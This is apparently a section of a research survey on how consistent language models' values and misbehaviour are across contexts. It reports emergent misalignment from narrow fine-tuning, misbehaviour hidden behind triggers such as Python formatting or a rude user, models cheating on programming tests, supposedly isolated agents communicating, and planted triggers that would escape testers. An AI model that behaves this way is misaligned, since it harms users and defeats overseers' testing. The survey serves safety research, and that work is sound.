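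Critics found that the rankings depend on how researchers ask. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared a five-point scale, whose midpoint let a model value lives in two countries equally, with a four-point scale without one. The unequal values appeared on the four-point scale. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that asking about the same moral scenario in several phrasings exposed inconsistencies that a single phrasing would have hidden.

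*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' choices change with context. Five models faced the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or while doing no particular task, and made over 1.2 million decisions in total. In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, from "better vibes" to life expectancy. Choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of the comparisons between contexts. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context also had a significant effect in 37 per cent of tests, while rewording the question did so in 10 per cent and changing the randomness of the model's answers in 5 per cent, about the rate expected by chance.

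A second experiment used 50 outcomes and a method like Mazeika's. The rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

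For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other varied across contexts by a factor of 2.47. That figure is the ratio of the highest of five estimates to the lowest, so noise alone would push it above 1. The typical ratio between any two contexts was 1.55.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with 33 significant country comparisons out of 60, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15. Five models that differ in many ways can't establish a trend, but these results are compatible with Mazeika's, because models could become more consistent within each context without becoming more consistent across contexts. An access table with several rows would describe this pattern. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) supports this possibility, finding that several rankings predict a single model's choices better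 than one does.

Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences changed or only its prediction of what readers wanted. A journalist who writes differently for two newspapers may have the same values when writing for both.

Coherent preferences may also have no effect outside the test that measures them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted a preference ranking to each of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94 per cent of new choices. They then set writing tasks in which the best entry would win funding for an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome an entry was written for preferred those written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Urging the model to do well produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time, so the judges could detect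 a difference in effort.

The rankings might belong to a separate fragment that guides the system's choices but not its writing. But the result doesn't require divided values, since a conscientious translator also works equally hard for a charity she loves and one she merely tolerates. Either way, the result shows that a coherent ranking is weak evidence of a goal the system pursues in every context.

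### Whether mistakes become more systematic

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied tasks with right answers. They divided a model's error into bias, its consistent tendency to go wrong in one direction, and variance, the scatter between attempts:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose mistakes have no consistent direction scores 1. The scores come from at least 30 attempts per question by Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions.

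Incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain the rise. The mistakes of larger Qwen3 models were more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

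The study can't fully separate random scatter from fragmentation, because each attempt at the science and general-knowledge questions came with different example questions in the prompt. The models also date from 2025, and the tasks had clear targets. Hägele and colleagues warn that bias could dominate if developers trained a system towards a badly chosen objective.

### Traits that spread and traits that wait for a trigger

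If one context can change a system's behaviour in all the others, its contexts are not well separated. Researchers found a case of this in 2025. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to write insecure code, and the models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) starts from this finding, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

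Dubiński and colleagues found that common remedies for misalignment often confine it to certain contexts without removing it. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent harmless chat. On ordinary questions, fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When instructed to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time. They also trained other models on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. These models later gave some harmful answers about fishing trips but none about road trips.

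The triggers that separate contexts work by resemblance rather than meaning, much as a picture of an octopus brings back some beliefs and not others. One group of models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" sometimes claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

A trait learned in one format can also appear in another and still depend on its trigger. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people, 100 of which showed a helpful character who began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of ordinary chats about new subjects where the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite.

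OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread beyond the context it was trained in. OpenAI had rewarded metaphors about creatures while training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. Replies in that personality made up 2.5 per cent of all replies but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. Yet during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI suggests that later training on the model's own outputs helped spread the habit.

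Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, offer an explanation of when traits spread beyond the context they were learned in. They fine-tuned 120 models, teaching four behaviours under 15 different opening instructions, and measured how much more common each behaviour was under its training instruction than under others. They also compared the internal states that each instruction produced before training with the model's default states. The further an instruction's states were from the default, the more the behaviour was confined to that instruction, with average correlations of 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other. On this account, a behaviour learned in the model's default role spreads to every context, while one learned in an unusual role tends to stay in that role. Both base models were small, and the contexts were all explicit instructions, so it is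 unclear how far this applies to contexts that build up over a conversation.

Other work suggests that misalignment spreads less uniformly. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) finds that misalignment carries over more readily to the same kind of task on a new subject than to a different task on a similar subject. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is brittle, and that one apparently rapid cure was largely a side effect of differences in the length of training answers.

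### What brings contexts together

Training can make a model less context-dependent, because every round changes the same weights. When Zhao and colleagues taught a model to cheat on programming tests in its default manner, then taught it to do the same under another instruction, the gap between contexts fell from 51.0 to 5.8 percentage points. Even a first round on an unrelated habit narrowed the gap for some habits taught later. Developers usually train models in several stages, so they may make a model less divided without intending to.

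The argument for coherence is strongest for long tasks, because they put several contexts into one record. An agent that researches a purchase, negotiates the price and writes the report can see its earlier statements when it makes later ones, and a single score for the whole job would penalise steps that undo each other. But Hägele's results suggest that behaviour also varies more on longer tasks, so an agent could be under more pressure to be consistent and still behave less consistently.

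Persistent memory, such as notes a system keeps between conversations, supplies the record that Thornley's rule requires. It need not merge the system's separate bodies of belief, because a system that looks up only notes resembling its current situation will retrieve what it wrote in similar situations, as people tend to. The form of the notes may also matter. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) kept the harmful text the same and varied how it entered the prompt. Presenting the text as demonstrations of how to answer raised misaligned behaviour on unrelated questions by 30.0 percentage points for financial material and 31.6 for sports, with no change to the weights.

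Copies of one model can also pass information to each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers and bias didn't change. Copies that pooled their answers would thus reduce their random disagreements but keep their shared mistakes.

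### Safer or harder to test

An aim that guides a system only in some contexts can't direct the steps of a plan that fall in other contexts. Divided systems may therefore be less able to pursue a dangerous goal over months and across many tasks, though none of these studies tests this directly. A divided system could still do serious harm within a single context, and long tasks, memory and communication weaken the divisions in the most capable systems.

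The disadvantage for testing is better documented. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a trigger and the model misbehaves in a quarter of those, roughly the rate Dubiński and colleagues measured for GPT-4o with the coding instruction. A tester who samples 300 ordinary conversations has a 93 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour, while a million conversations with the public would include about 250 cases. Testers can do better by imitating the contexts in which the model learned, but only if they know them, and a trigger may be hard to guess, as the Hitler example shows.

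Confining a trait to one context can reduce misbehaviour or make it harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues penalised a model for changing its default behaviour while they trained it under a different instruction. In one experiment on programming problems, this cut the rate of cheating from between 42 and 55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent under every instruction they tried, and preserved most of the gain in accuracy. When they applied the technique to models in which they had planted a trigger for misbehaviour, the models misbehaved less without the trigger and about as often with it, so a test that lacked the trigger would have been less likely to catch them.
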